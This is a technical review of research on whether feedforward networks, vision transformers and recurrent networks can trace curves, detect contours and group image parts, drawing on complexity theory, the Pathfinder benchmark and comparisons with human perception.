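People do not seem to trace curves by doubling. Ullman reported response times that rose roughly linearly with distance along the curve, whereas doubling would have added the same amount of time each time the distance doubled.

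### Transformers with a fixed number of layers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, examine how many layers a transformer needs for connectivity. Earlier work, including their own, had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of threshold gates that have the same depth for every input size and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input size. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. A wider transformer is still limited to TC0 unless its width grows faster than any power of the input size. Convolutional networks with fixed depth and limited numerical precision have the same limit, since they too consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps.

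Connectivity in graphs with two-way links is one of the hardest problems in another class, L. A computer can solve every problem in L with very little working memory, about enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. If threshold circuits of fixed depth could decide connectivity, they could solve everything in L. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a common conjecture is that they cannot.

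The limit on fixed-depth transformers is therefore conditional. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains why the limit is hard to prove. A few ReLU units, the standard units of modern feedforward networks, can imitate a threshold gate. Any proof that ReLU networks of fixed depth and reasonable size fail at some yes-or-no task would therefore prove that the task lies outside TC0, and in June 2026 proving strong results of that kind was still a central open problem. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) lists in *The Mathocalypse* some of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. That proof settles a related question about L but leaves this one open.

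Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can use the doubling algorithm to solve connectivity for any number of nodes, n, if its depth can grow with n. Their transformer has 17 opening layers, a block of two layers that runs log2(n) times, rounded up, and one final layer. One layer of the block checks every possible midpoint for every pair of nodes, and the other records which pairs have at least one midpoint that connects them. Most of the opening layers only identify which pair or triple of nodes each input position represents.

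By this count, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes, and 80 for about 2.1 billion. The 150 dashes of a Pathfinder image would take 34 layers if paths could be of any length, or 26 if the network only had to follow 13 links. But the transformer also needs n^3 blank input positions as working space. That is almost 3.4 million for 150 dashes, while vision transformers typically have a few hundred patches. The proof shows that the depth is sufficient, but it doesn't give a practical design for tracing curves in images.

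In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) relate transformers to massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. One layer of self-attention corresponds roughly to one round. This correspondence implies that transformers can solve connectivity more efficiently than graph neural networks, whose nodes exchange messages only with the nodes they are linked to. The gain is similar to the advantage of taking 4 rounds instead of 13 for the 14-dash path.

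Tracing a path in less than logarithmic depth would probably require a surprising discovery. *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (2021) states the "1-vs-2 cycles" conjecture, which many results about parallel computation depend on. The input is either one ring of n nodes or two rings of n/2 nodes each. According to the conjecture, no method can tell these apart in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than log n if each machine's memory grows no faster than n^δ for some δ below 1. The memory limit matters because the problem would be trivial for a machine that could hold the entire graph. As with Pathfinder, the problem is difficult because local checks can't determine the answer. Every node has two neighbours whether there is one ring or two.

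### Curves drawn in a plane

Pathfinder is a special case of connectivity in which the paths lie in a plane and do not cross, so results about graphs in general may not apply to it.

The communication argument does not apply to graphs drawn in a plane without crossings when the machines know the layout. *Massively Parallel Computation on Embedded Planar Graphs* (2022) gives algorithms for this case. If each machine has slightly more than n^(2/3) memory, the number of rounds does not grow with the size of the graph.

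A simple scheme for solid curves shows why the layout helps. It divides a 150-by-150-pixel image into 25 30-by-30-pixel tiles and gives each to a separate machine. A curve can leave a tile only through its border, which has 116 pixels. Each machine works out which border pixels are connected inside its tile and where any circles attach. Another machine combines the 25 reports, which cover 2,900 border pixels, and determines whether the circles are connected. In an image of n pixels, using tiles with sides of n^(1/3) pixels limits each tile to roughly n^(2/3) pixels, and the combined reports to roughly the same number.

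Massively parallel computation counts only rounds of communication, so each machine can do unlimited work on its tile. A neural network would need layers for that work too, so this result does not provide a shallow network for tracing curves.

The argument from circuits carries over, but it needs a stronger assumption. *Grid Graph Reachability Problems* (Allender, Barrington and colleagues, 2005) studies graphs whose nodes lie on a grid and whose links join only adjacent points, much like solid curves made of pixels. Several versions of the reachability problem are equally hard, including one in which no path branches or merges. They are also as hard as deciding who has won a finished game of Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

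Allender and colleagues showed that these problems are at least as hard as any in a class called NC1. Circuits for NC1 use two-input gates, and their depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. If a fixed-depth transformer could trace such curves in images of every size, TC0 would contain all of NC1, which complexity theorists generally doubt. The argument for general graphs requires only that TC0 misses part of L. Claiming that TC0 misses part of NC1 is stronger, because NC1 lies inside L.

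Restricting the curves further can remove the difficulty altogether. Allender's survey, *Reachability Problems*, mentions a very restricted grid problem that is complete for TC0, meaning it is among the hardest problems that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve. Tracing would also be easier if every curve ran from the left edge of an image to the right without turning back or crossing another. The third curve from the top would then stay third all the way across, so a network could match the ends by counting. This wouldn't work for Pathfinder because its curves wind too freely.

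### Fixed image sizes and training

These limits on fixed-depth networks apply to inputs that can grow without bound. For images of any fixed size, some feedforward network gives the right answer for every image, if only by storing all the answers. The longest paths in the original Pathfinder datasets have 13 links, so even the slowest method in the table fits easily into a 50-layer network.

ResNet-18 did poorly on long paths in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although 18 layers might also seem to be enough to trace them. Some of its layers presumably have to detect the dashes and their links, and its feature maps get smaller in later layers, which may blur neighbouring paths together. There may also be an 18-layer solution that training failed to find. We can't tell from the theory which of these explanations is correct.

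In at least one task, trained transformers seem to use depth about as efficiently as the theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the combined result of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Doubling the length of the series a network could handle took about five more layers. With the depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. The task involves no images, but the result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that widening ResNet-18 was a poor substitute for making it deeper.

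Some networks can also reuse a small number of layers by writing down intermediate steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a two-layer transformer can search a graph by writing out each node it visits and reading the list back before choosing the next. With suitable training examples, it can learn this method and apply it to new graphs. Extra layers let the network look further ahead before it writes anything. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) links, so seeing all 13 links of the longest Pathfinder paths would take seven layers. A single-pass image classifier has to look ahead along the whole path, because it cannot write out its steps and read them back.

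Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a large gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. They studied a simplified transformer in which each layer can join three known stretches of path, so each layer triples the reach instead of doubling it. They proved that L layers can handle distances up to 3^L links, and that no choice of nonnegative weights can extend this limit. Two layers reach 9 links and three reach 27, so the 14-dash path would take three layers.

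Ye and colleagues then trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But on graphs consisting of two separate chains of ten nodes, the networks got almost none entirely right. Two chains are about the simplest version of Pathfinder, and the longest distance within either chain is 9 links, which two layers can handle according to the formula.

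From their analysis of the simplified transformer, they attribute the failure to a shortcut. In a random graph, nodes with many links are likely to be connected to each other, so a network can do well by counting links without tracing paths. If too many training examples contain distances longer than the network can trace, training strengthens this shortcut, because the tracing algorithm gets those examples wrong. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs whose distances the network could trace, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

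Counting links would not help much with Pathfinder, where a dash in the middle of any path has two neighbours. But a network that is too shallow for the longest paths in its training set may learn a shortcut based on other cues and use it for all paths, including short ones that it has enough layers to trace. Its failures would then make it look less capable than it is.

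## Can a feedforward network detect contours as people do?

Detecting a contour should take less depth than tracing one, since the network only has to register that some elements line up. But many vision scientists assumed that detection also needs horizontal or top-down connections, because contours can take too many shapes for a feedforward network to store. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested this assumption on AlexNet, a 2012 feedforward network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, which they expected to do badly.

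### Twelve aligned patches among 256

Each image in the study is 512 pixels wide and contains 256 small striped patches, one per cell of a 16-by-16 grid. In half of the images, 12 of the patches follow a path that turns left or right by roughly the same angle at every step. Small angles give a smooth contour and large angles give a jagged one. Every image with a contour has a partner with the same background and patch positions, but with the 12 patches that formed the contour rotated at random, so a network can't use the spacing of the patches to detect the contour.

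Doshi and colleagues compared three versions of AlexNet. The first had random weights. The second had learned to name objects in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The third started from the ImageNet weights, and the whole network was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on about 5,000 contour images. They tested each layer by attaching a simple classifier that could only take weighted sums of the layer's output.

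Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The untrained network did not pass 60% at any layer, and the network trained on ImageNet peaked at 68%. The fine-tuned network reached 94.3%, but only in its later layers. Its accuracy was 59.6% when the classifier was attached to the second convolutional layer.

The network cannot have done this by storing whole contours. Its training images contained 416 contours at each of six turning angles. A path of 12 patches has 11 turns, each to the left or the right, so any angle above zero allows 2^11 = 2,048 shapes, even before counting different starting points and directions. The network still found most of the test contours, which were new.

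Two further checks suggest that the network had learned to use alignment, or good continuation. Doshi and colleagues first traced the network's answer back to the pixels that had pushed it towards "contour present". When the classifier read from a late layer, these pixels lay mostly along the contour, and the same patches contributed less when they were rotated at random. The researchers then shifted each contour patch sideways off the path, so that neighbouring patches stayed close together and kept similar orientations but no longer lined up. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew and was near chance at 8 pixels, about half the width of a patch.

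### PinholeNets

A large enough feedforward network can approximate almost any function, so Doshi and colleagues tested what AlexNet's success depended on. They built four networks, called PinholeNets, that they expected to fail. These have as many layers and filters as AlexNet but much smaller receptive fields. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer takes its input from a window 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, and 11, 17, 31 or 33 pixels wide in the PinholeNets. Neighbouring contour patches are about 32 pixels apart, so the smallest windows hold one patch at most and the largest hold parts of two.

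| Network | Window in fifth layer (pixels) | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on contours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| P17 | 17 | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| P31 | 31 | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| P33 | 33 | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet, half the usual training | 195 | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| AlexNet | 195 | about 56% | 88.8% |

The PinholeNets recognised objects nearly as well as AlexNet but were far worse at finding contours. An AlexNet with half the usual ImageNet training was no better than the PinholeNets at recognising objects, but it found contours as well as the fully trained AlexNet.

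Combining information from the whole image in a late layer did not make up for small receptive fields in earlier layers. When Doshi and colleagues attached the classifier to the second fully connected layer, where every unit draws on the whole image, the two smallest PinholeNets still detected contours poorly. The two larger ones improved but remained worse than AlexNet.

They infer from this that receptive fields have to grow gradually. Early units pick out short runs of aligned patches, and later units with larger windows keep the runs that continue and discard those that line up by accident. To see why this would work, suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 244 background patches has a one-in-six chance that a neighbour continues its line. The background would then contain about 40 accidental pairs, which would easily hide the 11 pairs in the contour. But only about one accidental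 run would reach four patches, since 244 × (1/6)^3 is roughly 1.1. A network that can check runs of four or more would therefore find the contour much more easily than one limited to pairs.

The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet looked for the individual units that would carry it out. The PinholeNets also lack AlexNet's max-pooling steps, which pass on only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so window size alone may not explain the gap between them and AlexNet. Accuracy rose by nine points from P31 to P33, whose windows differ by only two pixels, so their filters probably differ in some other way that matters.

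### The match with human observers

Doshi and colleagues also tested people online. In each trial, the observer saw a pair of images for half a second each, one with a contour and one without, and chose the one with the contour. The 1,000 pairs covered five turning angles from 15 to 75 degrees, and each person judged 200 pairs. Accuracy fell as the contours became more jagged. Some contours were also reliably harder than others with the same turning angle.

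A network gives the same answer to an image every time, so whether it is right or wrong says little about how hard it finds the image. Doshi and colleagues therefore used the strength of its response:

signal = (response to contour image − response to partner) / √2

Both responses come from the output unit for "contour present". They correlated this signal with the share of people who got each pair right.

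The AlexNet fine-tuned on the full range of curves matched people poorly, with a correlation of 0.19, because it was too good at jagged contours. Doshi and colleagues then fine-tuned 16 networks on a single turning angle each, from 0 to 30 degrees. The network trained at 20 degrees matched people best, with a correlation of 0.77, though the researchers had expected the closest match to come from the one trained on straight lines. Networks trained at 60 and 75 degrees had negative correlations, so they tended to respond weakly to the contours that people found easily. None of the networks were trained on human answers.

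They put the ceiling for this comparison at 0.786, the correlation expected between these observers and a second group of the same size. But a network adds no noise of its own, so a perfect model could reach about √0.786, or 0.89. The correlation also pools all five turning angles, so a network gets part of it just by doing worse on jagged contours.

The choice of observers made little difference. The main analysis used 78 of the 108 people tested. Of the 30 excluded, 19 had results that did not follow the group's pattern, and leaving them out could have made the group look more consistent than it was. With everyone included, the correlation was still 0.766, against a ceiling of 0.774.

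Twenty degrees may matter because neighbouring edges along natural contours often differ in orientation by about that much, so a visual system adapted to natural scenes could develop the same bias. In these networks, though, the bias came from the experimenters' choice of training images.

The close match doesn't show that people detect contours without recurrence. Half a second is long enough for recurrent activity like the tracing signal in monkeys to develop. The study also didn't run a recurrent network on the same 1,000 pairs. When Kim and colleagues made that kind of comparison on Pathfinder, the recurrent networks matched people better.

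### Contours without contour training

Fine-tuning shows what an architecture can learn, but people find these contours without thousands of labelled examples. Doshi and colleagues say they are not proposing fine-tuning as an account of how people acquire the ability. ImageNet training did not produce it in more modern networks either. Read-outs reached about 69% accuracy from a frozen ResNet-50 and 58% from a frozen vision transformer. On the related problem of recognising objects from broken outlines, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* found that most of over a thousand models performed near chance under many conditions.

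Doshi and colleagues suspect that training a network to name objects does too little to make it represent shape, because texture is often enough to identify them, and they suggest that a different training goal might help. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some support for that idea in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*. They studied masked autoencoders, feedforward networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of photographs, without labels or a contour task.

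When the middle of a line was hidden, these networks tended to continue the line if its visible ends lined up and drew something fainter or more blurred if they did not. In another test, Li and colleagues hid one segment of a longer contour, kept its two neighbours fixed and rotated five segments that were farther away. This changed the reconstruction, so the network was using more than the nearest segments.

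They then continued training one copy of the network on 100,000 natural images and another on "texforms", scrambled versions that keep much of the texture but break up the objects. Both copies had to complete the edges of shapes suggested only by their corners. Li and colleagues scored how closely the drawn edges matched the expected ones, from 0 to 1. The natural-image copy averaged 0.52 and the texform copy 0.26. Training on images of whole objects therefore seems to help a network complete contours.

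This partly answers the question Doshi and colleagues left open, but the tasks differ. A mask marks where the missing piece belongs, while the striped patches don't indicate where a contour might be. Both copies also started from a network that already completed contours, so the experiment shows more about how training can weaken this ability than about how it first arises.

### Uncrowding

Doshi and colleagues also studied a grouping effect that other researchers had said feedforward networks could not reproduce. The viewer looks at a vernier, a pair of short vertical lines with a slight sideways offset, and reports the direction of the offset. Drawing a square around the vernier makes this much harder, which is called crowding. Adding more squares in a row makes it easier again, which is called uncrowding. If stars replace some of the added squares, the task becomes hard again. The usual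 explanation is that the squares group together, separately from the vernier.

In their 2020 paper *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing*, Doerig, Bornet and colleagues argued that feedforward convolutional networks cannot show this effect. Each layer pools information from a wider area than the last, so the vernier's signal mixes with those of the surrounding shapes, or flankers. Adding flankers should therefore only worsen performance. They found this pattern in AlexNet and in two versions of ResNet-50, one of them trained to rely less on texture. When they covered parts of the image with noise, generally only the area around the vernier affected the answer. They proposed that feedforward networks would fail "independently of the specific ffCNN, training procedure and loss function".

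That view was still common in 2024, when *MindSet*, a toolbox for testing networks on psychological experiments, listed uncrowding as something standard networks cannot explain. Lönnqvist, Bornet and colleagues reported the same failure in CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. But they, like Doerig and colleagues, had fitted only a read-out to networks trained for something else.

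Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned all of VGG19, a 19-layer feedforward network with small filters. In the training images a vernier appeared beside a set of flankers, and in the test images the vernier was inside the flankers. With its ImageNet weights frozen, the network was at chance whenever there were flankers. After fine-tuning, the best run did well on the vernier alone and worse with one flanker, then improved steadily with three, five and seven.

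Only about two of eight training runs showed clear uncrowding, and in another the network failed to learn the task. AlexNet could not learn to judge a crowded vernier even when trained on crowded images, possibly because its first layer samples the image too coarsely.

A single success refutes the general argument from pooling, which claims that such success is impossible, but it doesn't show that the network groups shapes as people do. Doshi and colleagues varied only the number of identical flankers, whereas human uncrowding also depends on how the flankers are arranged, which is its most telling feature. A network that coped better with any long row of shapes would pass their test but would no longer match people once stars were mixed in with the squares.

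Frozen networks also do not explain all the earlier failures. In *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020) trained small networks from scratch to judge verniers and to recognise groups of identical shapes, shown separately. They then tested the networks on verniers inside the shapes. A feedforward network did not uncrowd, nor did versions with horizontal or top-down connections, but capsule networks did. In capsule networks, small groups of units repeatedly predict what the next layer should contain, and the network strengthens the interpretations on which most predictions agree.

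Adding recurrence was therefore not enough in that study, but a procedure for assigning parts to objects helped. Similarly, of the crowding models compared in *Beyond Bouma's window*, only LAMINART, which has a built-in grouping process, consistently produced uncrowding. Clarke, Herzog and Francis (2014), in *Visual crowding illustrates the inadequacy of local vs. global*, had already argued that labels such as "feedforward" and "feedback" are less informative about such models than they seem.

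The better evidence for recurrence in people comes from timing. Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues showed observers a vernier between two lines or between two drawings of boxes for 20 to 640 milliseconds. Both kinds of flanker caused crowding in short displays. With more time, performance improved greatly for the boxes but much less for the lines, although the edges nearest the vernier were the same. If longer viewing had only made the image clearer, it should have helped about equally in both cases. A capsule network showed a similar pattern as its rounds increased from one to eight.

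### Network depth and cluttered scenes

Adding layers to a network may partly substitute for the extra processing time that people use. Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, tested this with photographs of objects on three kinds of background: plain white, a scene where the object is common (such as a canoe on a river), or a scene where it is not. They tested 40 people and seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers. The people saw each image for 32 milliseconds before a scrambled pattern replaced it.

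People did best on white backgrounds and worst on backgrounds that didn't fit the object. The networks also did worst on backgrounds that didn't fit, but the drop in performance was smaller in deeper networks. The 6-layer network did better with a fitting background than with none, so it must have been using the background to guess the object. When Seijdel and colleagues covered parts of the images with a grey square, hiding the background affected the deeper networks less.

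They also trained four of the smaller networks on either whole photographs or objects cut out of them. Cut-out objects sped up learning in the 6- and 10-layer networks but helped the 18- and 34-layer ones much less, apparently because the deeper networks had learned to suppress the background.

Moving from CORnet-Z, a feedforward network, to CORnet-S, a recurrent one, changed the results in much the same way as moving from 6 to 18 ResNet layers. But CORnet-S is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate recurrence. A follow-up by Seijdel, Loke and colleagues, *Recurrent processing during object recognition*, found that information about the object appeared later in people's brain activity when the background was complex. Complex backgrounds also hurt shallow feedforward networks more than deep or recurrent ones.

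"Solves scene segmentation" somewhat overstates these results, because the networks named objects and were not tested on which pixels belonged to them. Seijdel and colleagues say the networks do implicit segmentation, meaning that they select useful features and ignore the rest. They contrast this with explicit segmentation, which labels the parts that belong together, and give curve tracing as a task that needs explicit segmentation.

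### Recurrence before integration

Doshi and colleagues propose that the brain does use recurrence to detect contours. Horizontal and top-down connections would first strengthen the responses to edges that probably belong to a contour. The feedforward hierarchy would then combine those edges into a representation of the whole contour, perhaps in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area.

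They argue that a strengthened response is ambiguous. A neuron that responds to one piece of edge might fire strongly because it has aligned neighbours, or because the edge has high contrast or exactly the orientation the neuron prefers. A later unit has to combine many such responses before the brain represents the contour itself.

Roelfsema and Houtkamp's account does not need a unit that registers a whole contour, because the raised firing rate itself marks which edges belong together. Such a unit is enough for detection, but not for Pathfinder, where every image contains two contours. AlexNet's output gives only the presence of a contour. Doshi and colleagues mapped which patches mattered by running a separate calculation backwards through the network, and the forward pass does not have to sort the patches into one curve or another.

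## Do vision transformers group image parts by self-attention?

AlexNet can detect that an image contains a contour without identifying which patches belong to it. Self-attention seems better suited to identifying them, because each layer of a vision transformer compares every patch with every other one. Whether this amounts to grouping depends on what a layer compares and how later layers use the result.

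### One layer of self-attention

Each patch enters a layer as a list of numbers, its features, which include information about the patch's position. The layer multiplies the features of patch i by three learned matrices to produce a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It then updates the patch in three steps:

1. Compare the query with the key of every patch j, giving a score s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d, where d is the length of the query.
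2. Turn the scores into weights, w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m)), where the sum runs over all patches m. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Add the weighted sum of the values, Σ w(i, j) v(j), to the features of patch i.

If an image had only three patches and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The patch would take most of its new information from the best match and a little from the others.

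Each layer has several attention heads, which make such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feedforward network then processes each patch separately, so patches exchange information only through attention.

An attention head that gave high weights to aligned edge segments would work much like the horizontal connections in the visual cortex, since a patch containing one segment of a line would take in information from the patches containing the next segments.

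But an attention head can link opposite corners of an image, whereas the hGRU's horizontal connections reach only seven pixels in each direction. The head also computes new weights for each image, while the hGRU's weights stay fixed after training. This difference in weights is smaller than it looks because, in Roelfsema and Houtkamp's account of the brain, a raised firing rate passes only between neurons that the image has already activated, so the image determines which of the fixed connections have any effect.

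Repetition matters more for path tracing. The hGRU applies the same connections for up to eight rounds, whereas a transformer runs each layer once, with different weights in each. A 12-layer transformer gets twelve rounds of exchange, which should be enough in principle for a 14-dash path, but it has to learn each round separately.

### Grouping by similarity

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, compare self-attention to relaxation labelling, an older computer vision method that gives each location a provisional label and adjusts it to fit the labels elsewhere. In a transformer, a patch's features correspond to the label, and the match between query and key measures the fit. Patches that match well become more alike and so form groups. Classical relaxation labelling repeats the adjustment until the labels are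 consistent, whereas a transformer layer performs it once.

They tested 11 pretrained transformers on images with four rows of simple shapes. The rows alternated between two kinds of shape that differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. For each channel of an attention module's output, they compared the average responses to the two kinds, A1 and A2:

grouping index = |A1 − A2| / (A1 + A2)

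They concluded that the modules group shapes by features such as colour. But the index is weak evidence for this, because a channel that responded only to red would score close to 1 on rows of red and green shapes, even if no information had passed between patches.

The formula for self-attention doesn't require grouping by similarity either. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a head can learn to match unlike things, such as the right end of one dash and the left end of the next. Path tracing needs this kind of match because the dashes in a Pathfinder image look much the same.

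Mehrani and Tsotsos also object to the word "attention". Human attention involves top-down signals, which a feedforward transformer lacks. When they showed the transformers displays with one odd item, the attention modules generally responded more strongly to the other items or the background than to the odd one.

### Scores on Pathfinder

In *Long Range Arena*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) included Pathfinder in a set of tests for transformers with long inputs. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and used the 1,024 individual pixels as inputs instead of patches. A standard transformer with four layers and eight heads, trained from scratch, reached 71.4% accuracy. The best of ten variants designed to save time or memory reached 77.1%. On Path-X, a version with images of 128 by 128 pixels, every network performed at chance.

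These scores helped give transformers a poor reputation for path tracing. Linsley, Malik and colleagues (2021) cited them in *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* when they wrote that vision transformers struggle with Pathfinder. Their own experiments used PathTracker, a video task in which identical dots move around and sometimes cross. The viewer decides whether the dot that starts at one marker ends at another.

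They trained each network on 20,000 videos with 14 distractor dots. TimeSformer, a video transformer pretrained on photographs, matched people on 32-frame videos with 14 distractors. It fell short of people when tested with 25 distractors, and it did much worse when trained and tested on 64-frame videos. Only a recurrent circuit they designed for tracking matched people throughout. A convolutional GRU, which is also recurrent, performed at chance even on the 32-frame videos, so recurrence alone did not solve the task.

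The *Long Range Arena* setup was hard for transformers in ways that had little to do with tracing. It treated brightness levels as unrelated symbols, so a network had to learn that level 200 is closer to 201 than to 10. On another of its tasks, recognising objects in small photographs, the standard transformer scored 42%. When Tay and colleagues put a small convolutional layer in front of it, the score rose to 75%. They did not report the same change for Pathfinder.

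Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, kept the same transformer but changed its training. Before training it to classify the images, they hid half the pixels in each training image and trained it to fill them in. This pretraining used no extra images. They also tested a larger transformer with a newer way of encoding position, and S4, the recurrent network that reads an image as a sequence of pixels.

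| Network | Pretraining on the task's images | Pathfinder, 32 × 32 | Path-X, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Long Range Arena* transformer | No | 71.40% | Chance |
| *Long Range Arena* transformer | Yes | 88.45% | 87.73% |
| Larger transformer | No | 76.64% | 84.72% |
| Larger transformer | Yes | 94.16% | 92.98% |
| S4 | No | 94.20% | 96.35% |
| S4 | Yes | 94.92% | 96.94% |

Pretraining removed about 60% of the small transformer's errors on Pathfinder without adding layers or images, so its original score was a poor guide to what four layers of self-attention can do. Pretraining takes extra computation, but Amos and colleagues still found significant gains when they matched the total computation. Even Pythia, a small language model, scored higher on Pathfinder when it started from weights learned on text (80.1%) than from random weights (74.3%).

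Without pretraining, the larger transformer scored higher on Path-X than on Pathfinder, although Path-X has 16 times as many pixels. Shrinking the Pathfinder images to 32 by 32 pixels may have made that task harder by blurring the gaps between neighbouring paths. To save memory, Amos and colleagues split each Path-X image into blocks of 4,096 pixels and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. The transformer still reached 93% on Path-X, even though no layer could compare every pixel with every other.

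With pretraining, the transformer came within a percentage point of S4 on Pathfinder but was still wrong on about one image in 17. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the hGRU and the ResNets, which received larger images with their two-dimensional layout intact.

Large vision-language models that had not been trained to follow wires did less well at it. In May 2026, *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* reported accuracies of 76.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 51.8% for GPT-5.4 and 12.5% for Sonnet 4.5. The models had to list the coloured dots along a wire in order. The share of answers still free of mistakes fell with each dot, which the paper interprets as a breakdown in tracking. But that share can never rise. A model with a steady 90% chance of getting each dot right would list five dots correctly only 59% of the time.

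### Objects in photographs

Patches in photographs differ in colour, texture and content, so a transformer has more to group them by than it has with white dashes. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, asked 72 students to judge whether two dots lay on the same object. One dot was at the centre of the photograph, where the students had to keep looking, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees away. The 1,020 trials used 255 photographs with four dot placements each. The students were right 90% of the time.

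To test a network, the researchers took its final features for the two patches under the dots. A small classifier, trained on about 30,000 other pairs, then used these features to decide whether the dots were on the same object.

| Network | Training | Large dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | DINOv3 | Yes | 91.9% |
| Transformer | DINOv2 | Yes | 89.0% |
| Transformer | Filling in hidden patches (masked autoencoder) | No | 80.7% |
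| Transformer | DINO | No | 76.5% |
| Transformer | Naming objects | Yes | 72.2% |
| Transformer | Naming objects | No | 70.6% |
| Convolutional | Imitating DINOv3 | Yes | 86.7% |
| Convolutional | Naming objects | Yes | 67.4% |
| Convolutional | Naming objects | No | 60.0% |

The DINO methods use no labels. They train a network to give consistent outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, which encourages it to represent the objects that the versions share.

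DINOv3 scored 21 points higher than a transformer of the same size trained to name objects, so self-attention alone does not produce good grouping. The training method does not explain the whole gap, because DINOv3 also learned from far more photographs. Among the networks trained on smaller datasets, the original DINO was only six points ahead. The convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3 reached 86.7% without self-attention, but this doesn't show that it would have learned this solution without a transformer to imitate.

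Adeli and colleagues also measured affinity, the similarity between two patches' internal features, as the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors x and y. This is x · y / (|x| |y|), which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In the better networks, the patches with the highest affinity to the central dot's patch were mostly on the same object as the dot. Networks with better affinity maps also tended to have features that better predicted people's reaction times (rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine networks).

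They then fine-tuned the four networks trained to name objects so that the affinities between all pairs of patches came closer to DINOv3's. Accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points. This is stronger evidence that affinities matter for grouping than the correlation was, since the researchers changed the affinities directly.

Training data also mattered for recognising broken outlines. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, 50 people and 1,038 networks identified objects from outlines made of scattered dots or short line segments. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 12 categories. They were right about half the time with 35% of the fragments present, while most networks were barely above chance.

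The number of training images correlated with a network's score at 0.81, while the type of network made little difference on average. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. GPT-4o came close to human performance without training on the task.

People and networks both did better with line segments, which show the direction of the outline, than with dots. The networks' advantage for segments grew with the amount of training data, so those trained on the most data seem to make more use of how the fragments line up. But the networks did not have to separate one outline from another, because each image contained only one object.

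### A signal for "same object"

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for grouping inside transformers with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's features without changing the network. For two patches with features x and y, it estimates

P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W y + b)

where W and b are learned. Like an attention head, the probe multiplies the features of one patch by those of the other. It worked better than a probe that only added up the features of the two patches.

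The probe was right for 90.2% of pairs with DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with a transformer trained to name objects, 82.9% with CLIP and 76.3% with a masked autoencoder. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6%. In Adeli and colleagues' study, by contrast, the masked autoencoder did better than the transformers trained to name objects. Adeli and colleagues used a more flexible classifier, so a low probe score may mean only that the information is in a form this probe cannot decode.

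Li and colleagues also made an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe linked patches that looked alike. In the middle layers it linked patches of the same object, and in the late layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together. A readout from the end of the network could therefore miss the distinction between individual cars that was present in the middle layers.

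The probe's output correlated only weakly with the attention weights in the middle layers (0.16 to 0.20), accounting for at most 4% of their variation. A strong correlation was unlikely because attention has other uses too. Li and colleagues also isolated the part of the features that the probe used and shuffled it among the patches at layer 18. The score for separating individual objects, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The features evidently carried useful information about objects, although the test assumes that this information separates cleanly from everything else.

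An average accuracy of 90% leaves room for consistent failures. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined how such a probe's output depends on the distance between two patches of the same object. With DINOv3 features, the estimated probability that they belonged together fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The curve was close to

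P(d) = a × exp(−d / 5.5) + 0.43

where d is the distance in patches. The part that depends on distance shrinks by almost two thirds every 5.5 patches.

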